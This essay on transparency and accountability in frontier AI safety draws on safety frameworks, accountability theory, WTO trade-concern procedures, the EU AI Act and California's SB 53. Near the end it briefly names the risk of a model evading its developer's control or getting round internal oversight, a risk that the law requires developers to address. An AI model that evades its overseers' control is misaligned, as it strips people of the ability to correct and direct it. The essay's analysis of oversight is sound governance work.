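# Transparency in AI accountability: published rules and two-way communication

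## What accountability requires, and what a safety framework is

Transparency in AI accountability concerns the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence systems, the promises they make about safety, and how other people can hold them to those promises. Companies and governments use "transparency" to mean two practices. The first is publishing rules, measures or test results where anyone can read them. The second is two-way communication, a continuing exchange in which people outside the company can ask questions, raise objections and get answers. Accountability is different from both. It has a fairly exact meaning in the study of government, and a company can do a great deal of either practice without becoming accountable to anybody.

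### What a safety framework contains

Most of the argument concerns one kind of document, the safety framework, in which an AI developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence written with guidance from over 100 experts, describes the core of these documents as "if-then commitments", which pair a level of capability with a response. In its example, if a model can meaningfully help novices create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the developer introduces stronger security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring.

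OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) has all the usual parts of a safety framework. It covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For each area, OpenAI writes a threat model, which describes how severe harm could come about, and sets two thresholds. According to OpenAI's summary, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a "High" capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm and a "Critical" one could open unprecedented pathways. The definitions for biology are fairly concrete. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, quotes them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A model reaches High if it gives someone with only a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 could offer. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert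 to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can complete the whole synthesis of a regulated or novel agent without human involvement.

OpenAI then tests the model, trying to draw out everything it can do, because a less thorough test could miss a threshold that the model had reached. Researchers call this capability elicitation. If a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI commits not to deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, safeguards must meet the same standard during development, whether or not OpenAI intends to release it.

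In OpenAI's procedure, a Safety Advisory Group made up of company leaders reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's management makes the final decision, according to The Decoder, in *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Whether a risk is small enough is a matter of judgement. Bengio and colleagues point out that AI safety frameworks, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power, typically set no explicit numerical limit on risk. Readers of the framework therefore learn which question OpenAI will ask itself, and that everyone with a say in the answer works for OpenAI.

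OpenAI has used the procedure. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. It had reached that conclusion the night before. Eleven days later, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework.

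Other developers' frameworks follow the same outline but differ in the details. METR compared twelve frameworks in December 2025 and looked for nine common elements. All twelve contained measures to prevent misuse of a deployed model, but only nine frameworks had thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and eight set conditions for halting development. According to Bengio and colleagues, Meta's framework has a High level at which the company does not release the model and a Critical level at which it stops development. NVIDIA scores models from one to five and refers the decision to an internal committee when a model scores five. xAI ties its thresholds to scores on public benchmarks.

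### How the documents spread

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), METR introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. The larger push came from governments. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, the United Kingdom and South Korea announced that sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, had each agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies signed later.

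Twelve of the twenty had published a framework by December 2025. Around the same time METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, named six signatories with no framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu. IBM had summarised its existing practices without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published one for AI that runs on devices. The promise was voluntary, and ten months after its deadline eight signatories had not kept it in the form they had agreed to. California and the European Union have since turned parts of the promise into legal duties, and OpenAI (2026) has published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to match them.

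The documents also keep changing. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since 2023, five of them from 2026. The contents page of the latest version, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), lists chapters on a safety roadmap, periodic risk reports and external review, so safety frameworks are already expanding beyond thresholds and responses.

The Seoul text has eight clauses, and AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, holds a copy as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Clauses I to V read like a template for what OpenAI later wrote. Companies are to assess the risks, set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, explain how safeguards will keep a model below them, and in the extreme not develop or deploy the model at all. The last two clauses cover transparency, both as published information and as two-way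 communication. In clause VII the companies undertake to "provide public transparency on the implementation of the above", except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. They should still share the details they cannot publish with trusted actors such as their home governments. In clause VIII they undertake to "explain how, if at all, external actors" take part in assessing the risks, the adequacy of the framework and the company's adherence to it.

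So publication and exchange were both present from the start, but the requirement to publish was stronger. Clause VII requires companies to provide information, with exceptions, while Clause VIII only requires them to describe whatever involvement there is, so a company that involves no one can comply by saying so.

The commitments do use the word "accountable", in the heading above clause VI. Under that heading, the companies promise to follow clauses I to V, to develop "internal accountability and governance frameworks" and to assign people and money to the work. In other words, each company answers to its own management. Whether that counts as accountability depends on what accountability requires.

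### Bovens's seven elements

The definition that scholars of government use most often comes from a paper about the European Union. Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration at Utrecht, complained in 2007 that the word had become "a dustbin filled with good intentions", and set out to give it a meaning narrow enough to let a researcher establish whether a given official or agency was accountable or not. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines it as a social relation with seven elements:

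1. there is an actor and a forum, and a relationship between them;
2. the actor has an obligation
3. to explain and justify
4. its own conduct;
5. the forum can ask questions;
6. the forum can pass judgement;
7. the actor may face consequences.

Here, the actor is an AI developer, and the forum is whoever the developer owes the account to. For Bovens, that could be a superior, a minister, a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist. He also allows the obligation to come from statute, from custom or from the organisation itself, as when it submits to a voluntary audit. A safety framework that a company wrote voluntarily can therefore still pass the test, but it fails if the company remains free to give any account it likes, or none.

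In practice, the accountability relation has three stages. First, the actor informs the forum about what it did, which after a failure usually means giving reasons as well as facts. The forum then questions the actor and may challenge both the information and the conduct. Finally, the forum passes judgment. Publication can accomplish much of the first stage, but it cannot accomplish the second by itself, because someone has to answer the forum's questions.

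Bovens knew that some colleagues would leave out the seventh element, the possibility of consequences, and count reporting and debate as enough. He keeps it because without it the actor is engaged only in the "non-committal provision of information". A forum that never punishes anyone can still hold people to account, as long as consequences are possible. These can include a fine, a veto, a call for resignation, or the ordeal of explaining oneself in front of television cameras. They can also come from someone other than the forum, as when an ombudsman exposes a failing and parliament acts on it.

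For Bovens, a company does not become accountable to the press and the public just by publishing its rules, even though journalists can be a forum and bad publicity a consequence. The explanation has to be addressed to a specific forum, "and not be given at random". He doubts that organisations are accountable to interest groups and the public at large for the same reason: there is often no clearly defined body that the organisation reports to and could debate with, and often no possibility of judgement or sanction. A newspaper that takes up a case, gets an interview and prints its verdict may well qualify as a forum, but merely having readers is not enough.

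The first thing he excludes is therefore transparency, which he argues is not accountability because it does not necessarily involve scrutiny by a specific forum. He still considers it a very important precondition, since a forum cannot judge without information.

Bovens also excludes consultation and participation from accountability. They let people give their views before a decision, whereas accountability concerns what the actor has already done, and they lack what he calls "the element of justification, judgement and consequences". A developer that invites fifty biologists to comment on a draft threshold has consulted them, but it has not given them any standing to ask, a year later, why it released a model that came close to the threshold. Two-way communication may therefore only be consultation, depending on what the two sides discuss and whether there can be consequences. Bovens admits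 that the line is thin in practice, because people who expect to answer for a decision tend to decide differently.

Writers on AI have adopted the same scheme. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) traces its three parts (requesting information, discussing it, and imposing a sanction) back to the Magna Carta of 1215. Under the charter, any four of twenty-five elected barons could bring a complaint to the king, and all twenty-five could enforce the charter by arms if he gave no redress. Kun notes that work on AI accountability tends to focus on the request and the response and leave out the discussion. He agrees with Bovens that there is no accountability without sanctions. He also describes the political scientist Staffan Lindberg's narrower view that the only sanction that belongs to accountability is the one for failing to answer.

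METR's comparison finds an element called "Accountability" in all twelve frameworks, and capability thresholds in fewer. But METR defines this element as *intentions* to set up internal and external oversight, which are reasonable to count in a survey of documents but don't meet several of the requirements on Bovens's list.

### Fox's two distinctions

Bovens offers a yes-or-no test of accountability. Jonathan Fox, a political scientist who studies how citizens hold governments and development agencies to account, instead distinguished degrees of both transparency and accountability. In *The uncertain relationship between transparency and accountability* (2007), he asked why disclosure so often fails to change how powerful institutions behave.

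Fox distinguishes between clear and opaque transparency. Clear transparency gives reliable information about how an institution performs, including who is responsible for what. Opaque transparency releases information that does not reveal how the institution behaves in practice, or that turns out to be unreliable. A report can be opaque however long it is.

Accountability can be soft or hard. It is soft when an institution has to answer questions about its conduct, a duty that Fox and others call answerability, and hard when the institution can also be sanctioned. Bovens would not call the soft form accountability, because the answers carry no possible consequence. This disagreement is about terminology, since both writers see a real difference between having to answer and facing possible sanctions. Fox's terms are more useful for describing a company that has to answer questions but can't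 be sanctioned.

A safety framework is partly clear and partly opaque in Fox's terms. OpenAI's framework names the group that makes recommendations and states that management decides, which is the sort of information about responsibilities that Fox would count as clear. But a framework describes what the company intends to do, so it cannot show what the company has done. Outsiders have little other information. Bengio and colleagues report that external assessments of whether developers comply with their frameworks "remain limited", in part because public information is scarce and no standardised external audits exist. Until someone can compare the framework with reliable evidence of what the company did, even the most detailed framework is opaque about the company's conduct, which is what accountability concerns.

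### A company that keeps every promise

Suppose a developer called Tamarind publishes a framework with three commitments. Tamarind will test every new model for the ability to carry out cyberattacks, publish the results in a system card (a report that accompanies a model and describes its tests, risks and safeguards), and post every change to the framework with the reasons. In March, Tamarind releases a model and, on the same day, publishes its system card, truthfully reporting that the model stayed below the threshold.

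A security researcher reads the system card and notices that the testers gave the model one hour for each task. She writes to ask whether anyone tried a full day, and nobody replies. When a parliamentary committee asks the same question, a Tamarind lawyer sends back a link to the card. Tamarind has published everything it promised and broken no commitment, but it hasn't answered the one question that might have changed somebody's mind about the release. In Bovens's terms, the company has informed, but it owes the researcher and the committee no justification, and neither can do anything about its silence. In Fox's terms, the card is clear about the score but opaque about how much weight the score deserves.

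Suppose Tamarind now holds a call with researchers every three months, and on the first call an engineer admits that nobody ran the longer test. This is a real gain, because the researchers could not have learned it from the card, but Tamarind can cancel the calls whenever they become uncomfortable. Soft accountability would begin once Tamarind had to answer, for example because a law entitled the committee to a written reply. If a court could then fine Tamarind for refusing, the accountability would be hard in Fox's sense and would also meet Lindberg's criteria, even if the committee had no power over the model or the one-hour test.

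## Two ideas of transparency and the case for each

Tamarind's system card is an example of publication, and its quarterly call is an attempt at two-way communication. There are good arguments for both practices, but supporters of each notice the weaknesses of the other practice more readily than those of their own.

### The case for publication

Publication gives every reader the same information. When a government prints its import duties, a multinational's lawyers and a man who sells bicycles out of his garage can read the same page, and neither needs to know an official. But somebody chooses who attends a meeting, and those people learn things that others do not. A researcher who has spent years criticising an AI developer can open its system card as easily as someone who hopes to work there, but she would probably not get the same invitations to meetings.

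Anyone can read a published text without asking permission, so it can also reach readers the publisher never had in mind. Most people will never read a safety framework, but they don't need to if a journalist, a rival or an academic reads it and reports problems to a regulator or a parliament. Original records are particularly useful for this because the minutes of a meeting are harder to spin than a press release about it.

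Published rules also let people plan. A business that wants to build a product on an AI model can read beforehand the conditions under which the developer would withhold the model. Economists have tried to measure the value of such information in trade. *The role of WTO Committees through the lens of Specific Trade Concerns* (Cassehgari Posada, Ganne and Piermartini, 2020), written by World Trade Organization staff, reviews some of the evidence. It cites Steinwender's study of the transatlantic telegraph, which found that the average price difference between identical goods across the Atlantic became smaller and less volatile after the cable opened. The gain in welfare was roughly what abolishing a 6 percent tariff would have achieved. The paper also cites an estimate by Lejárraga and colleagues that each additional transparency commitment in a regional trade agreement is associated with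 an increase of more than one percent in trade between the partners.

Neither result isolates the effect of publishing a rule. The telegraph carried news of prices and demand, and countries that sign many transparency commitments may simply be those that already want to trade with each other. The studies support the more modest claim that people make better decisions when they can find things out early and easily.

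Finally, a published text gives critics wording to cite that stays the same until someone changes it. People may remember an official's spoken promise differently. When the United States questioned South Korea at the WTO about a rule requiring radio tags on whiskey bottles, the US representative could cite the Korean tax service's official notice by number and date instead of relying on hearsay.

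All of these advantages depend on the reader being able to work out what the text means and whether it is true, and the argument for two-way communication starts with the readers who cannot do this.

### Why disclosure may not communicate

The philosopher Onora O'Neill made the best-known version of this argument in the BBC's Reith Lectures. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, O'Neill (2002) recalls that Socrates refused to write anything down because a text circulates without its author, who cannot answer readers' questions or correct their misreadings. She thinks his worry applies to modern institutions, which publish so much that no information seems too boring to release.

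Her argument is roughly that people want to use good judgement in trusting others, so they need to be able to tell when somebody is deceiving them. To do that, they have to trace a claim to its source and check it, ordinarily by asking the source. Publication supplies more claims but not necessarily any means of checking them, so it can leave readers with a lot of unsorted information and no better able to judge whom to trust.

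Publication can also make claims less candid, because people who know that everything they write will become public may "massage the truth". O'Neill's examples include head teachers who write bland, uninformative references and official reports that underplay sensitive facts. The equivalent for an AI developer would be a system card from which a lawyer has removed every sentence that might cause trouble.

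O'Neill also points out that public distrust seemed to grow as institutions became more open. This is the weakest part of the case. Many other things changed in those years, and she argues in the same lectures that the evidence of declining trust is poor, since people tell pollsters they distrust the water companies but still drink tap water. She is more careful in a later article, *Transparency and the Ethics of Communication*, which leaves open whether the apparent decline is misleading. Her case rests better on the lack of any means of checking than on this trend.

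In her book chapter *Presuppositions of Communication*, she set out what successful communication needs. The content must be *accessible*, meaning that it reaches the recipients; *intelligible*, meaning that they share enough of a language with the author to follow it; and *assessable*, meaning that they can interpret it and have some way to "check and challenge" it. She warns that digital media greatly widen access but often make assessment harder, because readers may not know who wrote something or where it came from.

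Tamarind's system card is accessible, since anyone can download it, and intelligible to people who know the tests. But the security researcher cannot assess the score, because the card has no information about how the model would have done with more time.

If Tamarind has a duty to answer her, that duty has to come from assessability. O'Neill writes in the chapter that communication is "always at least a two-way activity", but her reason is that recipients are active: they pay attention, interpret and judge. The reader of a novel does all of this without ever hearing from the novelist. The duty to reply will be stronger for some claims than for others. If a developer publishes the test questions, the model's answers and the marking scheme, outsiders can redo the sums without speaking to anyone. If the evidence is inside the company, they can assess the claim only if somebody answers their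 questions or lets them look.

The same problem arises in medicine. O'Neill (2004), in *Accountability, trust and informed consent in medical practice and research*, asked whether duties of transparency were more than requirements to disclose information, which overlook "the need for genuine communication". A hospital can give a patient a leaflet listing every complication of an operation and still leave her unable to decide whether to have it, and she may learn more by asking the surgeon one question.

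*Transparency and the Ethics of Communication* describes transparency as a one-sided standard that demands too little for effective communication, but also as "an effective antidote to secrecy". O'Neill doesn't conclude that institutions should stop publishing. She uses Socrates as an example, and acknowledges that we know what he thought about writing because Plato went against his view and published.

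Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, who study technology and its institutions, make a related argument about computer systems. In *Seeing without knowing*, they criticise the habit of assuming that people who can see a system also know how it works and can govern it. Anyone can download and inspect all the parameters of an openly released AI model, which are billions of numbers, but nobody can tell from reading them whether the model would help to make a weapon. Knowing about a system also doesn't give people the power to govern it. The researchers on Tamarind's call know that nobody ran the longer test, but they have no influence over the release.

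So seeing is not sufficient for knowing, but it may still be necessary, and the Dutch childcare benefits case suggests that it often is. The Dutch tax authorities used a learning algorithm to help assess claims, and it disproportionately flagged people with a migration background, with ruinous results for many families. When some families tried to challenge the system, officials said they could not access the algorithm's inputs. More visibility would not have guaranteed those families justice, but without it their challenge was nearly hopeless.

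### How much exchange is enough

Two-way communication covers a range of arrangements that are far from equal. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly wealthy democracies, has a ladder for the relations between governments and citizens that helps to sort them:

- *Information* is a one-way relation. The government produces material and citizens receive it, whether they asked for it or not.
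- *Consultation* is two-way. Citizens give their views, but on questions that the government has chosen.
- *Active participation* is a partnership. Citizens help to set the agenda and shape the options, although the government still makes the final decision.

A developer that publishes its framework is on the bottom rung, and one that asks for comments on a draft threshold is on the consultation rung. On the top rung, outsiders could propose a threshold that the company had not thought of or did not want.

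The ladder ranks how much say people have in a decision not yet made, so even its top rung is participation, which Bovens distinguishes from accountability. Giving people more say is worthwhile, but it leads more directly to better rules than to accountability for keeping them.

Exchange also has drawbacks that come from its strengths. A company can hold a useful conversation with thirty people but not with a million, so someone has to choose who takes part. People with time, money and good connections will tend to be chosen. Unless someone writes the answers down, they benefit only those who heard them. The company can also end the conversation. Publication avoids these problems, which is a reason to look at a system that tries to combine the two.

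### Trade law begins with publication

World trade law began with rules on publication and added exchange later. Article X of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a 1947 treaty whose rules passed into the WTO in 1995, requires governments to publish their trade laws, customs rules and relevant court decisions promptly, so that other governments and traders can learn them. A government may not enforce a new or heavier restriction on imports before officially publishing it. It must also administer its rules uniformly and impartially, and provide tribunals that can review customs officers' actions. Like the commitments AI companies made in Seoul, Article X has an exception for confidential information, including information whose disclosure would harm the legitimate commercial interests of particular firms.

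A published rule helps an importer a good deal because she can read it, plan for it, and cite it to a customs officer who has made up a different one. But she learns of the rule only once it is final, and a government can fulfil its duty to publish while enforcing an unreasonable rule, such as a labelling requirement that only local printers can meet.

Requirements for products, such as labels, safety standards and inspections, cause many of these quarrels, and a separate WTO agreement covers them, the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT). It adds a procedure that begins before the rule exists. A government that wants to introduce a new requirement goes through these steps:

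1. It publishes a notice that it intends to act.
2. It notifies the other members of its draft through the WTO, if the draft departs from the relevant international standards and may significantly affect trade. It has to do so early enough to be able to change the text.
3. It gives the other members time to comment, which should be at least 60 days, and it must discuss their comments and take them into account. Each member also maintains an *enquiry point*, an office that has to answer reasonable questions from other members and from interested people abroad.
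4. It publishes the final measure before it comes into force, so that traders can adapt.

A member that is still unhappy can then raise the matter as a *specific trade concern* in the TBT Committee, where all the members meet. It does not have to wait for the procedure to finish, and it can raise a concern about a measure that nobody has notified.

In this scheme, the notice, the notification and the final text are publication, while the comments, the enquiry point and the committee provide two-way communication about the same documents. In 2004, for example, Brazil notified a draft that set minimum quality requirements for spirits. Barbados and three other Caribbean countries sent written comments, and Barbados then asked in the committee why the draft contained no definition of rum and did not mention fermentation. The rum producers could see these omissions because Brazil had published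 the draft, but they had to ask about them because drafts rarely include reasons for what is left out.

The duty to answer is useful only if countries fulfil it. Indonesia once used the committee to request a reply to a written enquiry it had sent to the European Union's enquiry point on 25 June 2016. New Zealand complained that it had never received a written response to its concerns about European wine rules. China notified its requirements for wireless network products on 31 January 2006, and they came into force the next day. In each case, the committee gave the aggrieved country a place to complain, in front of the other members, that the earlier steps had failed.

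The TBT Agreement requires its committee to meet at least once a year so that members can consult each other. Members developed the practice of raising specific trade concerns under that clause, though no article sets it up by name. It became a separate agenda item only in 2004. Each concern gets its own number so that members can follow it from one meeting to the next.

### What 555 trade concerns show

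Cassehgari Posada and colleagues read and classified the 555 concerns that members raised between March 1995 and March 2018. They wanted to know what these concerns added to the notifications, and whether raising them helped to settle arguments before they became formal disputes.

Only 46 percent of the concerns related to drafts that governments had notified in time. Another 32 percent related to measures that nobody had notified, and 22 percent to measures that governments had notified only after adopting them. Questions therefore clarified published texts and also brought unpublished ones into the open. The economists describe this as a sort of reverse notification, in which the country affected by a measure announces it because the country responsible has not.

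They also infer that a large share of all technical measures is notified late or not at all, but that doesn't follow, because countries complain where something has gone wrong. A higher share of complaints will therefore involve missing notifications than of trade measures in general. Counting notifications doesn't help much either. Between 1995 and 2017, governments made 96 percent of their notifications under the draft-stage procedure, but that figure leaves out the measures they never notified.

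Members only sought information in about 16 percent of the concerns, only questioned whether a measure complied with the rules in just under a quarter, and did both in most. Of the requests for information, 42 percent were for clarification, and 27 percent were for a government to notify something. Members kept asking for clarification even when they already had the notification, which is good evidence that publication alone did not tell them enough. These members had a great deal at stake and civil servants to help them, so ordinary readers would presumably need even more help.

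The committee also puts pressure on the country that introduced a measure to justify it in front of all members, any of whom can join in. In a formal WTO dispute, by contrast, the complaining country has to prove that the measure breaks the rules. The committee is therefore cheaper for a small country without a large legal department. In 63 percent of the questions about compliance, on average, members alleged that a measure restricted trade more than necessary. The economists conclude that members likely write less restrictive rules as a result. This is plausible, but their data cover only the questions, not any revisions to the rules.

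Their claims about settling arguments need more care. Of the 535 concerns that never led to a dispute, they count 475, or 89 percent, as resolved, most of them within a year. But members don't report how a concern ended, so "resolved" means only that nobody raised it again for 24 months. The country that raised it may have received a good answer, taken the matter elsewhere, or given up. The economists acknowledge this and recommend that members report outcomes, as they already do in the WTO's committee on food safety and animal and plant health.

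The economists present their comparison between drafts and finished rules as their main contribution. Of 289 concerns about drafts, 7 led to a formal dispute, or about 2 percent. Of 266 concerns about measures already in place, 13 did, or about 5 percent. They argue that an official can still change a draft, whereas a government that has adopted a rule has to back down in public. This makes sense, but the numbers are small, and a gap of this size would turn up by chance more than one time in ten even if drafts and adopted rules were equally likely to end in a dispute. Governments might also adopt their most contentious measures without showing anybody a draft, in which case the difference would come from the measures themselves and the early questions would deserve less credit.

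Discussion in the committee did not settle every dispute. Among 54 disputes about technical barriers, 22 followed a concern raised in the committee, and 15 of those went all the way to an adopted ruling. Of the 32 disputes without a previous concern, 20 ended at the stage of consultations between the two countries. The economists think the committee had already settled the easy cases, leaving those in which public opinion or a political quarrel was behind the measure. The committee's discussions may also have already achieved whatever consultations could. Either way, these discussions took place alongside a court-like procedure that could rule against a government, and it is hard to say how frank the answers would have been without it.

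The committee's membership limits what AI developers can learn from it. Its members are governments, and each introduces rules of its own that it will have to answer questions about next year, so all of them have a reason to keep the practice going. A company has no such reason to answer a researcher, because the researcher has nothing that the company will need to ask about. The exchange is also less open than the documents. A bicycle importer can read the draft but has to persuade her government to speak for her in the committee, and much of the discussion takes place between pairs of countries. The European Union files comments with other members' enquiry points but raises only about a fifth of them as concerns in the committee.

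Still, the Seoul commitments have no equivalent of the notice of a draft, the enquiry point or the committee. A published safety framework offers roughly what Article X does in trade law, but without the tribunals.

### Explaining oneself to people who don't understand

Some philosophers think that publication does harm that its supporters overlook. Nguyen (2022), in *Transparency is Surveillance*, starts from O'Neill's remark that public officials will produce evasive statements, and argues that something worse can happen. We rely on experts because they understand things that the rest of us do not. When we require them to justify themselves to everybody, some will invent reasons that sound good. Nguyen argues that the honest ones will do more damage, because they will start to act only on reasons that outsiders can follow, and the public will lose the benefit of their expertise.

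Nguyen's main example is Charity Navigator, which rates charities. For years, its ratings depended mainly on how much of each donation reached the people it was meant to help, rather than paying for the charity's staff and offices. That seems sensible to a donor who knows little about charities, and Nguyen admits that he used the ratings himself. People who worked in charities protested that, beyond a certain point, cutting overheads makes a charity worse, because it can't hire the right specialists or pay them properly. But donors followed the ratings, so charities had to compete to cut overheads.

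Something similar could happen to a safety framework. A developer that wants to satisfy outsiders has an incentive to tie its decisions to a test score, since anyone can compare a score with a threshold. Its own specialists may think the test misses the danger and say they became worried after a week with the model, but that kind of judgment is hard to publish as a threshold. xAI's framework, which sets thresholds on public benchmarks, is the sort of document this pressure would produce, whatever xAI's reasons for choosing them.

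Nguyen doesn't want to abolish transparency. Experts' sensitivity comes from judgements they can't put into words, but those judgements can also conceal bias and corruption, and publicity suppresses all three. He recommends using transparency with care, where the stakes are high and corruption is likely. The stakes are certainly high for models that might help someone build a weapon. A developer also earns money from releasing a model, so its staff's intuition that the model is safe deserves less deference than a doctor's diagnosis.

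A second reply is to choose a better audience. Nguyen's problem arises when the people judging cannot follow the reasons. O'Neill suggested that real accountability provides independent judgement of professionals' work by people with enough time and experience to assess the evidence. A biologist who questions a company's biologists can hear the reasons that a threshold leaves out. In conversation, an expert can also explain why a number is misleading, as the charity workers tried to do. The public still has to trust the questioner, but trusting one person who has asked awkward questions may be easier than judging a hundred pages of biology.

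A bolder view is that experts may sometimes hide complications from the public for its own good. *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust* (Moore, 2018) answers an argument along these lines by the philosopher Stephen John. It begins with a 1961 survey suggesting that 90 percent of doctors who diagnosed cancer would choose not to tell the patient. Moore replies that concealment can backfire when it is discovered, and that it does most harm where people already distrust the experts. AI companies are therefore poorly placed to risk concealing things from the public.

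### Explanations that the company controls

Lawyers who criticize the European Union's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk, argue that its drafters replaced transparency with "communication", and that this was a step backwards. They use "communication" in a different sense from O'Neill, so their argument is not the reverse of O'Neill's complaint that transparency falls short of communication.

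For these critics, transparency in its original sense means disclosure, in which outsiders see the document, data or source code itself. In communication, the holder keeps the material secret and describes it to outsiders in words of the holder's choosing. The European Central Bank is an example outside AI. When people pressed it to be more open, it presented transparency as explaining its decisions in a well-structured way, while resisting access to the underlying records. Communication in this sense is one-way, as in a corporate press release, because the audience has no part in deciding what it covers.

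The draft AI Act left a lot of room for such accounts. Suppliers of high-risk systems had to make them "sufficiently transparent" for the organisations using them to interpret the results, and had to provide instructions covering matters such as accuracy and known limitations. They could do this without revealing how a system worked inside. The public would get a database whose entries the suppliers filled in themselves. Regulators had much stronger powers, including access to training data and, where they could justify it, source code. But they would mostly learn about failures from the suppliers' own reports, and confidentiality rules limited what they could pass on.

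Technical explanations of AI decisions have the same weakness. Many AI models are too complicated for anyone to follow, so engineers build a second, simpler model that imitates the first and use it to produce reasons a person can understand. The imitation is only approximate, since a perfect one would make the original unnecessary, and it may rely on different features of the case. Two such methods can also produce different reasons for the same decision, so the supplier can pick the one it prefers. Someone who has lost a benefit could receive a clear but incorrect explanation and have no way to find out that it is wrong.

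Parts of this criticism are out of date. The version of the Act that the European Union adopted in 2024 lets people complain to a regulator, which gives the regulator information that the supplier doesn't control. It also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that affect them, though the original objection can still be raised against this right, since the organisation that made the decision writes the explanation.

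Defenders of explanation also make a fair point that publishing a system's billions of parameters would tell a person who has lost a benefit nothing. But she can be given an explanation that is also open to checking, since an expert acting for her, or a regulator, can compare it with the system itself. The critics object to explanations that nobody can check, and O'Neill would object to them too, because they aren't assessable.

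A company can therefore hold a call with researchers every three months and still practise only one-way communication. If Tamarind's staff show slides for an hour and answer two questions they selected in advance, the researchers hear only what the company chose to tell them. The call becomes two-way when the security researcher can ask her own question about the one-hour limit. She can assess the engineer's answer if someone outside the company can compare it with the test logs.

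## Publishing a safety framework

Publishing a safety framework is the first step towards accountability, because outsiders cannot otherwise tell whether the framework is good or whether the developer follows it. California law requires publication, and a similar law takes effect in New York in January 2027.

### What a published framework makes possible

The most basic benefit of a published framework is that outsiders can compare a company's conduct with it. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, and the magazine Fortune reported the omission. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that xAI had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results. Critics could therefore point to xAI's own commitment instead of having to argue about what a responsible company ought to publish.

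Publication also lets readers compare companies. OpenAI commits to "halt further development" of a model at its Critical thresholds until the safeguards are good enough, while xAI writes only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" in some circumstances. Naver, a South Korean internet company, promises to test its models every three months or whenever their performance increases sixfold. Seven of the twelve developers that Stelling and colleagues studied do not commit to a regular schedule. Critics can cite Naver's commitment if one of those seven claims that a schedule is impractical.

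It is less certain whether such comparisons make companies improve. Stelling and colleagues write that research suggests the comparisons do, particularly when a company's reputation affects whom it can hire. But the research they cite concerns other industries, and one reference, presumably included by mistake, is to a study of contraceptive knowledge among adolescents in Nigeria.

Finally, when a company publishes a description of its procedures, someone may later be able to show that the description is false, but only if it is precise. If Tamarind writes that it tests every new model for the ability to carry out cyberattacks, an employee can disprove this with a record showing that one model wasn't tested. Tamarind's claim to take cyber risks seriously is too vague for any document to disprove.

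### California's publication law

Until recently, American developers published frameworks voluntarily and could withdraw them at any time. That changed in California with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of the most advanced AI.

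In the opening findings of California's SB 53 (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), the legislature acknowledges that the major developers had already made publishing safety frameworks an industry practice, but says that not all of them report in a way that is "consistent and sufficient".

Only large frontier developers have to publish a framework. A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model whose training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 computing operations. A *frontier developer* is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A *large frontier developer* is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenues of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Because the test is the previous year's revenue, a start-up could raise $10 billion from investors and train a frontier model without having to publish a framework until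 the year after its revenue passed $500 million.

The Act addresses *catastrophic risk*, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. The Act does not cover everyday harms, such as a chatbot's bad medical advice to one person.

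#### The framework

A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that covers ten topics. Most are familiar from the voluntary documents. The developer has to describe how it:

- sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and tests for them
- applies safeguards, and reviews whether they are adequate before it deploys a model or uses it extensively in-house
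- uses third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards
- protects unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft or tampering
- responds to safety incidents
- manages the risks of using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets round the company's oversight

The other topics are how the developer draws on standards and best practices, updates the framework, and makes sure its staff carry it out.

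The most important of the four verbs is "comply with", because under the Act a company that breaks a promise in its framework risks a penalty as well as the embarrassment it risked before.

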